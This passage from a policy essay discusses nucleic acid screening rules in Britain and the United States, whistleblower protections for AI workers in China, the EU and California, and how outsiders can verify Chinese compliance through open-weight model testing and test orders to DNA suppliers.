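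The objection is therefore sound, but exposing a fault doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed. Twenty years after the smallpox purchase, Britain still has only voluntary guidance, and the United States has only just begun to require screening for some buyers. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe American policy as a series of reactive steps by government and industry since scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002. In terms of the example, American society may have a high chance of finding a fault but a much lower chance of fixing it.

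China also has courts and proposals that could protect employees. ChinaFile describes a Hangzhou court that ordered compensation for a worker whose employer dismissed him after AI took over much of his job. It also compares whistleblower rules. The Model AI Law, still only a scholars' draft, would penalise retaliation with at least 12 months' wages and protect people who raise broad safety concerns, whereas the EU's act protects reports of specific breaches. California's SB 53 protects some AI employees, but the United States has no equivalent federal law. In China, an employee who is in a dispute with a company is far safer than one who embarrasses the state.

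Foreign governments should therefore give less weight to a Chinese rule on paper than to an identical American one, unless they can check compliance some other way. They can do so for two of the most important risks, because outsiders can test any open-weight model after release, and authorised investigators can place test orders with DNA suppliers that sell abroad. Neither method works for a pathogen laboratory, where outsiders depend on what Chinese officials or laboratory staff are able to tell them.
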